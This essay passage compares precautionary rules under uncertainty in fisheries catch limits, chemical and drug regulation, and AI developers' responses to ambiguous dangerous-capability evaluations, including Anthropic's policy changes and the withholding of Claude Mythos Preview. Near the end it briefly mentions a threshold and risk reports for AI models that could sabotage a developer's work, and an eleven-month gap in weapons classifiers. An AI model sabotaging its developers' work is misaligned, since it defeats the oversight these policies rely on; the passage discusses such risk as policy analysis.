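These percentiles apply to different quantities and different harms, so comparing them doesn't show which agency is more cautious. Falling below Blim may damage a stock for years, which justifies a stricter standard than a single year of overfishing does.

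Ralston and colleagues describe setting σ as a purely technical matter and choosing P* as a policy decision. On the US west coast, a scientific committee sets σ, and the council, which has to weigh fish against livelihoods, chooses P*. The council therefore has to state its tolerance for risk openly and can't hide it in an optimistic estimate of the stock.

### Who has a reason to pay for research

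All these rules permit more fishing, or more accidental deaths, when the evidence is more precise for the same best estimate. People who want access therefore have a reason to pay for surveys, and can benefit from admitting how little is known.

The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Harvest Specifications Impact Analysis for 2027-28 Biennium* (2026) shows how much a new assessment or better data can raise a catch limit. For arrowtooth flounder in 2027, the overfishing limit is 12,152 tonnes and the catch limit under the default rules is 7,947. That 34.6% reduction matches the schedule for a stock with moderate data ten years after its last assessment. A new assessment with the same best estimate would shrink the reduction to 23.8% in the first year managers used it, allowing about 1,300 more tonnes. If the data were good enough to move the flounder into the top category, with a P* of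 0.45, the catch limit could rise by about 3,400 tonnes, or 43%.

Research can also lead to lower limits. The overfishing limit for sablefish falls 62%, from 39,085 tonnes for 2025 to 14,935 for 2027. Some of this may reflect a real decline in the stock, but the fall is far larger than the 6.5% uncertainty cut applied in both years. Fishing companies that expect a lower estimate have a reason to avoid a new assessment. The yearly growth in σ discourages this only slightly for data-rich stocks, because the cut rises from 6.1% to 10% over a decade.

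Fishing companies also share the benefit of a survey with every other boat in the fishery, so each would prefer somebody else to pay for it, but an AI developer would keep most of the benefit of testing its own model.

Better enforcement has a similar reward. In the gag example, managers who could keep the actual catch closer to the target could set a higher target at the same P*. Likewise, an AI developer that could show its safeguards work reliably could release a more capable model at the same level of risk.

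### Testing a rule in simulation

Agencies can use management strategy evaluation to test a rule before they rely on it. An analyst simulates a fish population whose true size is known, then generates imperfect survey data like those scientists would collect. The analyst estimates the population's size from those data, applies the rule, removes the resulting catch from the simulated population, and repeats these steps over simulated decades in many runs.

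Agencies decide in advance which probabilities are acceptable. New Zealand requires at least a 50% chance of reaching the target stock size, no more than a 10% chance of falling below a "soft" limit that triggers a rebuilding plan, and no more than a 2% chance of falling below a "hard" limit at which managers consider closing the fishery. Under its *Criteria for defining multi-annual plans as precautionary*, ICES likewise judges a management plan by the probability of the stock falling below Blim.

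A fishing rule can seem careful and still perform badly. The workshop that Albertsen and colleagues describe simulated 68 stocks under several general rules. The ICES rule was the least robust when the assumptions about how many young fish a stock produces were wrong. In these simulations, it led to the lowest long-term catches and the highest risk of a stock falling below the danger line.

One cause was where Blim was set. Scientists often set it at the smallest stock size ever observed, as they approximately did for blue whiting. Across the stocks in the workshop's database, Blim ranged from 1.3% to 38% of the size that the stock would reach without fishing, and for about half it was below 10%. Because the trigger is Blim multiplied by a margin, a badly placed Blim gives a badly placed trigger even when the margin is calculated carefully.

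The workshop recommended setting many limits as a share of the unfished stock size. A second workshop raised four main concerns about the proposals, and ICES reported no consensus on a revised framework. Another workshop, *Workshop on the calculation and evaluation of new reference point*, found that results were not very sensitive to the trigger value. The fishing rate and the choice of Blim may therefore matter more than the exact size of the margin.

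Cautious rules have also done well in simulations. Memarzadeh, Britten, Worm and Boettiger used methods from AI and robotics to find fishing plans for 109 fish populations, accounting for uncertainty in future growth, deaths and current stock size. The science writer Helen Hill reports in *Artificial Intelligence Helps Manage Global Fisheries* that their approach increased the share of stocks predicted to recover by 2050 by up to 30% compared with traditional methods, mainly by avoiding collapses. Britten said the algorithm had roughly rediscovered the precautionary principle. But the result depends on the team's own population model, and no fishery has yet tested the prediction.

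Evidence from real fisheries is less specific. The 2020 study that Hilborn co-wrote found that regions with less developed management had about three times the fishing rate and half the fish abundance of intensively managed regions. This supports management in general, but the regions also differ in wealth, enforcement and data quality, so it doesn't show how much the margins for uncertainty contributed. Froese and Pauly add that studies reporting improving stocks may reflect phantom recoveries.

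### No fishing until there is evidence

A percentile rule needs an estimate. Nobody had one for the central Arctic Ocean, where melting ice was opening water that boats had never fished commercially. Nine countries and the European Union signed an agreement in 2018 not to allow their vessels to fish there commercially until there are conservation measures based on science. It took effect in 2021 for an initial 16 years, and then renews for five years at a time unless a party objects.

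The agreement also commits the parties to joint research and monitoring, and allows limited exploratory fishing under agreed conditions, so it resembles holding a model back for testing more than banning it permanently. The countries could accept it easily because the area had no fishing industry and few boats could reach it. A government that imposed the same rule on a busy fishery would put people out of work at once, as Canada did in 1992.

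### Too little precaution or too much

Some critics think these margins are too small. Froese and Pauly recommend using the lower confidence limit when a model is doubtful, which would be much stricter. At a σ of 0.5, the lower end of a 95% interval is 38% of the best estimate, compared with 94% under a P* of 0.45. They also ask why scientists who knew that certain assessments were biased did not correct the estimates or greatly widen the stated uncertainty.

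Peter Abrams and colleagues raised a related objection in 2016 about Antarctic toothfish, a slow-growing species caught in the Ross Sea. They argued that managers did not know enough about the fish or its ecosystem to call the fishery highly precautionary, and that errors in the structure of fisheries models justify higher limits than those in common use. Ralston's comparison of successive assessments captures some structural error, but it misses any mistake that all the assessments share.

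Other measures don't depend on the latest stock estimate. Froese and Pauly list letting fish reproduce before boats catch them, using less damaging gear, closing some areas to fishing, and taking fewer of the small fish that larger animals eat. These still help if the estimate is badly wrong, although managers need other information to design them well.

Precaution also reduces food and income. At a P* of 0.40, there is a 60% chance that the permitted catch is below the true overfishing limit, so the rule usually restricts boats more than necessary. For a poorly known stock, boats give up about 40% of the estimated limit. The loss can spread to healthy species, because boats that catch several kinds of fish together may have to stop when they reach the limit for the weakest species. The Lenfest Ocean Program's *Buffers for Scientific Uncertainty in Stock Assessments* notes that it is unclear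 how large these margins should be, and that finding a minimum could allow larger catches.

### What an AI version would need

The ICES formula is easy to adapt to time horizons. Suppose a developer decides that a time horizon of 40 hours, a working week, is dangerous. Because the danger now lies above the limit, the trigger is set below it, at 40 × e^(−1.645σ). METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, implies a σ of about 0.64 and a trigger of about 14 hours. If METR could measure the model as precisely as it measured GPT-5, σ would be about 0.36 and the trigger would rise to 22 hours, so the developer could release a more capable model without added safeguards.

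The best estimate of 12 hours is below both triggers. But if the developer calculates σ from only the upper half of the lopsided interval for Opus 4.6, σ is about 0.87, the trigger falls below 10 hours, and the estimate exceeds it. Fisheries agencies agree on how to calculate σ before they see the result, and an AI rule would also have to specify the method in advance.

The calculation also needs a σ that includes more than sampling error. To estimate it, several teams could independently test the same model with their own tools and tasks, then compare their results as Ralston and colleagues compared stock assessments. Researchers have reanalysed METR's data in several ways, but those studies share most of their tasks, so they probably understate how much independent evaluations would disagree. No one has a collection of repeated dangerous-capability evaluations comparable to the 81 stock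 assessments.

The 40 hours would be harder to justify. Biologists can at least look for the stock size at which the number of young fish falls, though they often struggle to find it. Researchers have no similar data on the time horizon, or the uplift to novices, at which catastrophes become likely.

An AI rule would also have to treat old evidence differently. A fish stock may grow or shrink after an assessment, so it makes sense to widen the interval in both directions. New AI models are nearly always more capable than earlier ones, so a developer relying on an old test would have to raise the estimate as well as widen the interval. At METR's recent doubling times, a 7.5% annual increase in σ would be very small compared with a year's progress.

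Researchers can already test part of such a rule by simulating models with known success rates and counting how often the rule restricts a harmless one or misses a dangerous one. They can't yet simulate the consequences with much confidence, because they lack a tested account of how a missed danger leads to harm, or of how developers and attackers would respond to the rule. Fisheries scientists, by contrast, have equations for population growth that they can compare with decades of catches.

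The fisheries percentiles do not apply to AI models either. A 45% chance of mild overfishing may be acceptable because managers can reduce the catch the next year, but a developer can't recall published model weights. A gradual rule is more realistic for a model on the developer's own servers, since the developer can vary how many people have access and which requests the filters block.

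## Environmental and health regulation: late action and false alarms

Fisheries scientists usually learn within a few years whether a catch limit was too high, but a regulator deciding about a chemical may wait decades to learn whether the decision was right. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) collected 14 such decisions, all about "well-known hazards", including radiation, asbestos and mad cow disease. The agency, which supplies environmental information to the European Union, asked an expert on each hazard to date the first warnings, describe how people used or ignored them, and set out the costs and benefits.

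The gaps were often long. Doctors reported the first radiation injuries in 1896, and a clear warning about asbestos followed in 1898. The agency found that misplaced certainty that there was no harm had delayed action in most cases, and that a lack of political will seemed to matter even more than a lack of trusted information. A second volume in 2013 added 20 case studies, including lead in petrol and mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan (IISD, 2013). Many repeated the lessons of the first volume.

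### Asbestos: a century from warning to ban

In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first female factory inspectors, warned that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs. *Asbestos*, by Gee and Greenberg, describes what followed. A London doctor, Montague Murray, treated a man of 33 who said he was the only survivor of ten people in his workroom. Murray described the case to a government inquiry in 1906, but added that the disease was now less likely because factories took more trouble over dust. Nobody checked the other nine deaths. The same year, a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among asbestos textile workers. British officials investigated twice more by 1917 and found too little evidence to act. By 1918, insurers in the United States and Canada, who would have to pay if they missed a danger, were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

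The first health study of asbestos workers appeared in 1930. It covered 363 people and found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in about a quarter of them. The rate was 66% among those with at least 20 years in the job and zero among those with less than four. These figures were probably too low, because the study excluded people who had already left because of illness. Britain introduced dust rules in 1931, but they covered only part of the manufacturing process, and inspectors brought just two prosecutions in the next 37 years.

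Evidence linking asbestos to cancer took longer to emerge. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that people who had worked with asbestos for 20 years or more had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. Five years later, researchers in South Africa reported 47 cases of mesothelioma, a rare and usually fatal cancer, and found earlier contact with asbestos in all but two. Some of the patients had played on waste dumps as children. Britain still did not take cancer into account when it set a new dust limit in 1969. It banned all forms of asbestos in 1999.

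By then the epidemiologist Julian Peto was forecasting about 250,000 cases of mesothelioma in the European Union over 35 years. Including other asbestos-related diseases, the total could reach 400,000 deaths. A Dutch study estimated that banning asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared the Netherlands 34,000 of an expected 52,600 victims and 41 billion of 67 billion guilders in costs. Greenpeace commissioned the study, so its figures need some caution. But a large effect is plausible because mesothelioma appears on average about 40 years after exposure, which is also why some 18,600 people would have fallen ill even with the earlier ban.

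Gee and Greenberg blame part of the delay on a "latency lacuna". Lung cancer from asbestos takes 20 to 25 years to appear. By the time researchers had measured the harm from one level of dust, factories had reduced the dust, and companies could argue that the finding no longer applied. Nobody could prove them wrong for another 20 years. Trials of AI models also go out of date, but they tend to understate the current danger because models become more capable.

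Scientific uncertainty explains only the first third of the delay in acting on asbestos. Before 1930 an official could reasonably have doubted how common the disease was, though tracing nine dead workers could easily have helped settle the question. After 1930 the government had evidence that most long-serving workers fell ill. The next 69 years of delay had more to do with weak enforcement, a company whose directors tried to suppress Doll's results, and the fact that the harm fell on workers and their families. Asbestos is therefore a weaker argument for acting on ambiguous evidence than the 101-year gap suggests.

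### A treaty signed before the science was settled

Governments moved much faster on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in aerosol sprays, refrigerators and foam. According to the University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC's*, the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina warned in 1974 that these gases could deplete the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light. The United States banned CFC propellants in aerosols in 1978, and 20 nations signed a framework convention in Vienna in March 1985.

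During those years the US National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of the eventual loss of ozone from about 16.5% in 1979 to 5% to 9% in 1982, and to 2% to 4% in 1984. In 1985 Joe Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported a far larger seasonal loss over Antarctica. No model had predicted it, because the models left out chemical reactions on the surface of ice clouds. As with northern cod, the outcome fell outside the whole range of estimates.

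When governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, scientists were still arguing about whether CFCs or natural shifts in air circulation had caused the Antarctic ozone hole. Two weeks later, scientists reported results from research flights that gave strong evidence that chlorine from CFCs was the cause.

The treaty at first required industrial countries only to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs at the 1986 level, starting in mid-1989. Deeper cuts came in stages, beginning four years later, so a government that doubted the science was initially committing itself only to stop the growth in use. Developing countries with low consumption got ten more years.

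The treaty also set dates for reconsidering the cuts, requiring expert panels to assess the science, environmental effects, technology and economics in 1990 and at least every four years after that. The parties could then change the cuts by a two-thirds vote, provided that the majority accounted for at least half of total consumption. Such changes bound every party without a new round of ratification, and the parties soon used this power.

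| Meeting | Limits on the main CFCs in industrial countries |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze from 1989, 20% cut from 1993, 50% cut from 1998 |
| London, 1990 | 50% cut by 1995, 85% by 1997, full phase-out by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75% cut by 1994, full phase-out by 1996 |

Substitutes made the first step and the later ones practical. American aerosol makers had already switched to other propellants. Nothing was ready for refrigerators, but DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had indicated in 1986 that it could develop alternatives in about five years if regulation created a market for them, which the treaty did. Some early replacements also damaged ozone, though less than CFCs, and the parties later had to phase those out too.

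The original cuts would have halved emissions, but concentrations would have kept rising because the main CFCs stay in the atmosphere for roughly 50 to 100 years. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that stabilising concentrations would take a cut of about 85%. The 1987 text was valuable mainly because it made later cuts easy to adopt. In March 1989 ministers meeting in Brussels accepted the need for a complete phase-out. Farman, in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, credited this result to "good fortune rather than good judgement".

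Slides from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) cite a United Nations estimate that action on CFCs avoided 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts. Such figures compare the real world with a simulated one, but the chemistry behind the simulation is well understood. Mégie (2006) argues that if governments had acted before the mid-1980s, they could have prevented the damage, or repaired it sooner, at a modest extra cost.

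### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Every hazard in the agency's first volume turned out to be real. The editors had invited industry representatives to send in cases where precaution proved unnecessary, but received no suitable examples. For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, searched the literature and found 88 cases that critics of regulation had described as false alarms, but agreed with that description in only four.

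They used the definition from *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). A false alarm requires that regulators acted against a suspected risk and that later evidence gives at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the activity did not pose that risk. The table counts the cases in their list.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
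|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only one of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Precaution would have created another risk | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three false alarms were a US label warning that the sweetener saccharin caused cancer in laboratory animals, the slow approval of food irradiation, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned, which it did only weakly.

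In January 1976, 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a swine flu virus similar to that of the 1918 pandemic, and one died. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. The feared epidemic never came, but about 40 million people had received the vaccine by December, when officials suspended the programme because of a rare nerve disorder that was several times more common among the vaccinated. They had received reports of 107 cases and six deaths.

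The decision was still defensible. Officials expected to spend $135 million, and the 1968 pandemic had cost the country $3.9 billion. If vaccination could prevent half of such a loss, the programme was worth its price at any probability of a pandemic above about 7%. Including lawsuits, the programme eventually cost roughly $225 million, which raises that threshold to about 12%. One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until a clearer signal came. Officials thought distribution would then take too long, because in 1957 doctors had given only about a quarter of the doses before large outbreaks began. Storing the vaccine would have allowed more time to decide whether to use it, but the suggestion was never openly discussed.

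Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is "misplaced", but their classification supports a narrower claim. They count a case as a false alarm only if scientists are confident that there was no risk, which excludes all 32 disputed cases. If all 32 turned out to be harmless and to have been regulated, there would be 36 false alarms among the 88 cases. Evidence on some of the disputed cases has since shifted towards no harm. For example, a 2024 review commissioned by the World Health Organization found with moderate certainty that mobile phones probably do not cause brain cancer.

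The definition also leaves out harm from alarms that officials resisted. British parents vaccinated fewer children after the MMR scare, but the scare does not count because health agencies never restricted the vaccine. The definition also excludes the six cases in which a precaution might cause damage of its own, though this is Sunstein's main complaint about precaution. A verdict of "real risk" means only that there was a hazard and that people or nature were exposed to it, so a risk could qualify even if the rule against it cost a hundred times more than the harm it prevented.

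Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently, and they publish the full list so that others can try. Most of the 88 cases come from a few books and articles written to expose needless regulation. The study's strongest finding is that these critics' lists include real hazards, among them asbestos in schools, second-hand smoke as a cause of lung cancer, and the destruction of the ozone layer. The entries in such a list therefore need checking before it is cited as proof that precaution usually fails. However, the 88 cases are not a sample of all precautionary rules, so four out of 88 is not an estimate of how often such rules are mistaken.

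### What precaution has cost

Economists have tried to measure the harm done by precaution without first deciding whether an alarm was false. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi, Japan shut down all its nuclear power stations and burned more fossil fuel instead. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) found in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* that electricity prices rose, people used less power, and more of them died in very cold weather. They estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 cities with 28% of Japan's population. If people elsewhere responded in the same way, the national figure would be about 4,600.

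The three economists compare their estimate with the 1,232 deaths attributed to the evacuation, and conclude that the shutdown killed more people than the accident. A government deciding whether to restart reactors needs to compare the shutdown's deaths with those it might prevent in a second accident. To save 4,600 lives on average, the shutdown would have had to remove about a one-in-ten chance of an accident that killed 46,000 people, a toll well above official estimates for Chernobyl. The shutdown also spared Japan some risk of losing land and homes, and the estimate leaves out deaths from burning more coal and gas. On balance the evidence suggests that closing every reactor for years did more harm than good, though it does not rule out that a shorter closure for inspections was justified. By Hansen and Tickner's definition, the shutdown would not be a false alarm, since reactors can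 melt down.

Slow approval of medicines is the other well-studied example. In 1992 the US Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, and reviews became much faster. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that earlier access to drugs saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Their extreme upper limit for the harm from drugs approved in this period and later withdrawn as unsafe was 56,000 years. The law funded faster reviews and left the standard of proof formally unchanged, so the result supports faster testing more than weaker tests.

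*Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) examines how much proof a drug should need for approval. Drug trials conventionally allow a 2.5% chance of approving a treatment that does nothing. The researchers used data on how deadly each disease is to weigh the harm from approving useless drugs against the harm from rejecting good ones. The best limit was between 23.9% and 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, and between 1.2% and 1.5% for prostate cancer. The conventional limit was therefore much too strict for pancreatic cancer and somewhat too lax for prostate cancer.

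Patients bear both the risks and the benefits of a new drug, and a doctor can stop prescribing it. Much of the harm from a misused AI model would fall on people who never used it, so the drug figures cannot determine how strict an AI threshold should be. They do show that delay can cause a measurable number of deaths.

### What case histories can establish

Suppose regulators receive 100 early warnings about new products and ten prove correct. A book about those ten will describe ignored warnings that came true and leave out the other 90. The 2001 volume has this weakness because it covers hazards that were already notorious when they were selected. A collection of false alarms has the opposite weakness, since it leaves out the warnings that proved correct.

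Successful precaution is also hard to recognize. If a ban prevents a disease, nobody gets sick, and people may later decide that the ban was unnecessary. Ozone depletion is an unusual case because scientists can measure chlorine in the air and calculate what would have happened without the Montreal Protocol. Even so, people classify the case in incompatible ways. The European Environment Agency lists it among its late lessons, while IGSD's *How Montreal Protocol Applied Precautionary Principle* (2021) calls it a "spectacular" application of precaution. It also appears among the 88 alleged false alarms because three critics once denied the danger.

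Counts of cases are therefore nearly worthless as a guide to how cautious a regulator should be. The histories are more useful for tracing how particular mistakes persisted. When harm appears decades after exposure, as with asbestos, a regulator who waits for victims has already allowed most of the damage. Evidence of an earlier stage, such as dust in the lungs or chlorine in the stratosphere, is available in time to be useful.

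The size of each mistake depended heavily on whether it could be reversed. Officials stopped the swine flu programme within a few months, but nobody could undo the injuries the vaccine had caused or remove asbestos fibres from workers' lungs. Precautions can also be hard to reverse. Hansen and Tickner argue that regulators can catch over-regulation quickly, but two of their four cases suggest otherwise. The FDA withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon in 1968 and did not approve irradiation for spices until 1983. The saccharin warning of 1977 stayed on American products until 2000.

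Neither of those decisions came with a review date, and neither did Britain's asbestos rules, which remained largely unchanged from 1931 to 1969. The parties to the Montreal Protocol were required to review its cuts in 1990, and they tightened them that year. The contrast is only suggestive, because CFCs also had affordable substitutes and a dramatic discovery had drawn attention to the problem. But a review date would have helped with both kinds of error, by exposing a weak asbestos rule sooner and ending a needless saccharin label earlier. Setting one takes little effort, and regulators can agree to it before the science is settled.

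### Setting limits from the cautious end of the interval

Toxicologists have a rule for setting exposure limits before anyone has measured the harm to people. They usually start from animal studies, which tend to be small. Under the older method, they took the highest dose at which a study found no statistically significant harm and divided it by a safety factor, often 100.

Under this method, a company that tested fewer animals was likely to get a higher limit. With ten treated animals and ten untreated ones, three sick animals against none is not significant at the 5% level, even in a one-sided test, so a dose that sickened 30% of the treated animals could pass as harmless. With 50 animals in each group, at most four sick animals against none, or 8%, could pass.

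In 1984, the statistician Kenny Crump proposed an alternative, the benchmark dose. This is the dose that causes a small, chosen increase in harm, usually an extra 10% of animals falling ill. Toxicologists estimate it by fitting a curve to the results, then use the lower end of its confidence interval, not the best estimate, as their starting point.

Suppose that 20 of 50 rats fall ill at 100 milligrams of a chemical per kilogram of body weight per day, and that none do without it. A simple curve for the probability of illness at dose d is

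P(d) = 1 − e^(−bd).

A 40% rate at 100 milligrams gives a b of about 0.0051, and the curve reaches 10% at 20.6 milligrams. But the true rate at 100 milligrams could be as high as 53%, the one-sided 95% upper bound. In that case b is about 0.0075 and the curve reaches 10% at 14.1 milligrams. Toxicologists would divide this lower dose by 100, allowing a factor of ten for the difference between rats and people and another ten for differences among people.

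| Rats ill at 100 mg | Best estimate of benchmark dose | Lower bound | Limit for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 10 | 20.6 mg | 8.8 mg | 0.09 mg |
| 20 of 50 | 20.6 mg | 14.1 mg | 0.14 mg |
| 80 of 200 | 20.6 mg | 17.1 mg | 0.17 mg |

The best estimate is the same in every row, but the larger study nearly doubles the permitted exposure. A company that wants a higher limit has a reason to run a better study, as fishing companies do under rules that get stricter as uncertainty grows.

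The lower bound accounts for sampling error but not for uncertainty about the shape of the curve. If illness increases with the square of the dose instead, the best estimate in this example rises from 20.6 to about 45 milligrams. Regulators therefore ask for tests at several doses and fit several curves, much as researchers have refitted METR's time horizons. The factor of 100 is partly a convention, and it affects the final limit more than the confidence interval does.

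Toxicologists use a 10% increase in illness among test animals as a reference point because an ordinary study can measure it. The same increase in a human population would be a disaster, so they apply a safety factor to reach an acceptable risk. An AI developer could do something similar by measuring how much a model helps novices with a common intermediate step, taking the upper end of the interval, and adding a margin for the rest of the task. The toxicologists' factor rests on decades of comparisons between species. The developer's margin would be much harder to defend because nobody has yet compared laboratory results for AI models with what attackers go on to achieve.

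## What AI developers did when results were ambiguous

In 2025, AI developers began to get test results that didn't settle whether a model was dangerous, and they had no record like the toxicologists' to guide them. Most of the well-documented cases come from Anthropic because it has published the most about its responses.

### Biological weapons and Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than its earlier models had, because it could no longer rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. Anthropic had not concluded that the model could do this.

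Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required the company to act as though a new model had passed a capability threshold unless staff could show that the model was well below it. To show this, staff had to identify the most likely routes to harm, test the model without its safety training, give it the tools a realistic attacker would have, and forecast how much its results might improve before the next round of tests. Anthropic predicted in a footnote that there might be a long period when staff could not show either that models were close to a threshold or that they were well below it.

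The rule had the same effect as restricting a model unless its whole uncertainty interval lay below the threshold. People at the company didn't have to agree on a best estimate, because the rule depended only on whether the evidence was good enough to rule out the danger.

The safeguards included classifiers, automated filters that check users' requests and the model's answers. Anthropic also had to protect the model's weights from criminals, terrorists and less targeted state hacking, and expected this to occupy roughly 5% to 10% of its employees. Anthropic (2026) later described the burden on its operations as reasonable. Most customers never ask for detailed help with dangerous viruses, so the company could keep selling the model while it remained unsure.

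rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers for chemical and biological weapons. The company had not noticed the gap earlier, and finding it led the company to revise its past assessment of that risk upward. Treating a model as though it has passed a threshold gives little protection if nobody checks the safeguards as carefully as the model.

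In July 2025, OpenAI applied its safeguards for "High" biological capability to ChatGPT agent, a system that can operate a computer, as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the system had reached that level. In February 2026, it did the same for hacking with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Google DeepMind sets an early-warning alert below the level of ability it considers dangerous, much as ICES sets a trigger above the size at which a fish stock is in danger. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro's hacking results set off such an alert. The company concluded that the model had not reached the dangerous level, but sped up its work on safeguards.

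### The zone of ambiguity

By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests that the company could run quickly. It could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing those tests was not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a large laboratory trial, but its results were also ambiguous, and newer models had already surpassed the ones tested. The company called this position a "zone of ambiguity".

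Ambiguous results undermined one of the policy's original purposes. Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, it could use the evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act. Its doubts were enough to justify its own safeguards, but it called them a weak case for asking others to do the same.

The same problem had arisen with automated research. One threshold in version 2.2 was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The company had planned to rule this out by showing that a model could not do something easier, a wide range of software tasks that take people two to eight hours. METR's time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was already within that range, so the easier test was no longer much use.

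In a note dated 10 February, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold, but said that ruling this out confidently was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It had already promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every future leading model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. The Opus 4.6 report took some staff time, but it gave outsiders much of the argument that Anthropic would have had to provide if the model had crossed the threshold.

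Two weeks later the company replaced the whole policy. The table compares the old version with version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Question | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What if staff cannot show that a model is below a threshold? | Act as though it has passed | Publish the evidence and an assessment of the risk |
| What if the required safeguards are not ready? | Use interim measures; failing those, withdraw the model or delete its weights, and pause training of equally capable ones | Pursue the company's own planned safeguards; promise delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
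| What is the threshold for AI research? | Automating an entry-level researcher, with a higher level for dramatic acceleration | Automating or dramatically accelerating large, top-tier teams, read as two years of progress in one |
| Who checks the assessment? | Internal and outside experts give feedback | Outsiders must publish a review if a model is past the research threshold and the public report is heavily redacted |

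Anthropic kept its existing safeguards for biology. It also added a threshold for models that could plausibly sabotage the company's work. This threshold applies before any model can replace a researcher. The new policy is therefore stricter in places, and its largest change concerns delay.

Anthropic promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has a model past the research threshold, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. Under version 2.2, a lack of clear evidence about the model led to restriction, but under version 3.0, neither promise applies if Anthropic lacks clear evidence about competitors. Anthropic clarified in April that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, but it has not promised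 to do so outside those two situations.

Anthropic also said it made the change because governments had moved slowly and because some of the safeguards needed at higher levels might be impossible for one company to provide. It cited a RAND report's conclusion that protecting a model against top-priority attacks by the most capable states was "currently not possible". It argued that if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

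Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* accepts that logic but objects that the policy's one real constraint lasted only until it became a competitive disadvantage. The article notes that investors valued Anthropic at about $4 billion when it made the promise and $380 billion when it dropped it, but admits that the timing does not prove a connection. Nathan Calvin, another critic, included the abandoned commitment in a list of complaints that Zvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Chief executive Dario Amodei answered with a list of costly choices the company had made for safety, including strict biology filters and the delay of Claude Mythos.

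A pause is worth less if a rival would cause much of the same harm anyway. This argument from competition is sound, but it applies just as much when the evidence is clear. Ambiguity adds to the problem because rivals are less likely to join a pause that rests on a disputed result. That is a good reason to drop a unilateral promise that is burdensome to keep, but a poor reason to drop one that is easy to keep. Anthropic drew roughly this distinction between its research and biology safeguards.

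### Holding back Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave defenders a head start by offering Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. Unlike in the biology case, there was little doubt about the model's ability, because it had found thousands of serious software flaws. The uncertainty was about whether general release would help attackers more than defenders, and how soon another company would release a model as good.

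Anthropic's most prominent decision to hold back a product was a judgement that none of its capability thresholds required. In version 2.2, Anthropic had listed hacking as an ability to investigate, said that the right threshold was unclear, and mentioned tiered access and phased release as possible responses. Version 3.0 has no separate hacking threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi calls it odd that the company still left hacking out of its main threat models in August.

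Commentators disagree about how much revenue Anthropic gave up by withholding Mythos. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes and disputes the podcaster Rob Wiblin's argument that the sacrifice was large. Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown from $9 billion to $30 billion in three months, and Wiblin thought that releasing Mythos would probably raise it to hundreds of billions. Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* gives the company's revenue for July to September, half a year later, as $16.8 billion. That is an annual rate of about $67 billion, and Wiblin's estimate was several times higher.

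The benefit is also in dispute. *How good is Mythos?* argues that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 tied with Mythos Preview on every hacking evaluation both had taken, including broader challenges set by the UK's AI Security Institute. On a Microsoft benchmark, Mythos scored almost exactly what the earlier trend predicted. If that is right, the restriction gave defenders a head start only until a comparable model became widely available. A short head start can still be valuable, because a company that fixes a flaw in that time is protected from every later model that could have found it.

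### A reassuring conclusion on weak evidence

In its first risk report under the new policy, published in February 2026, Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. Most of the company's automated tests of research ability no longer distinguished between models, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) explains why this was weak evidence. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 45%.

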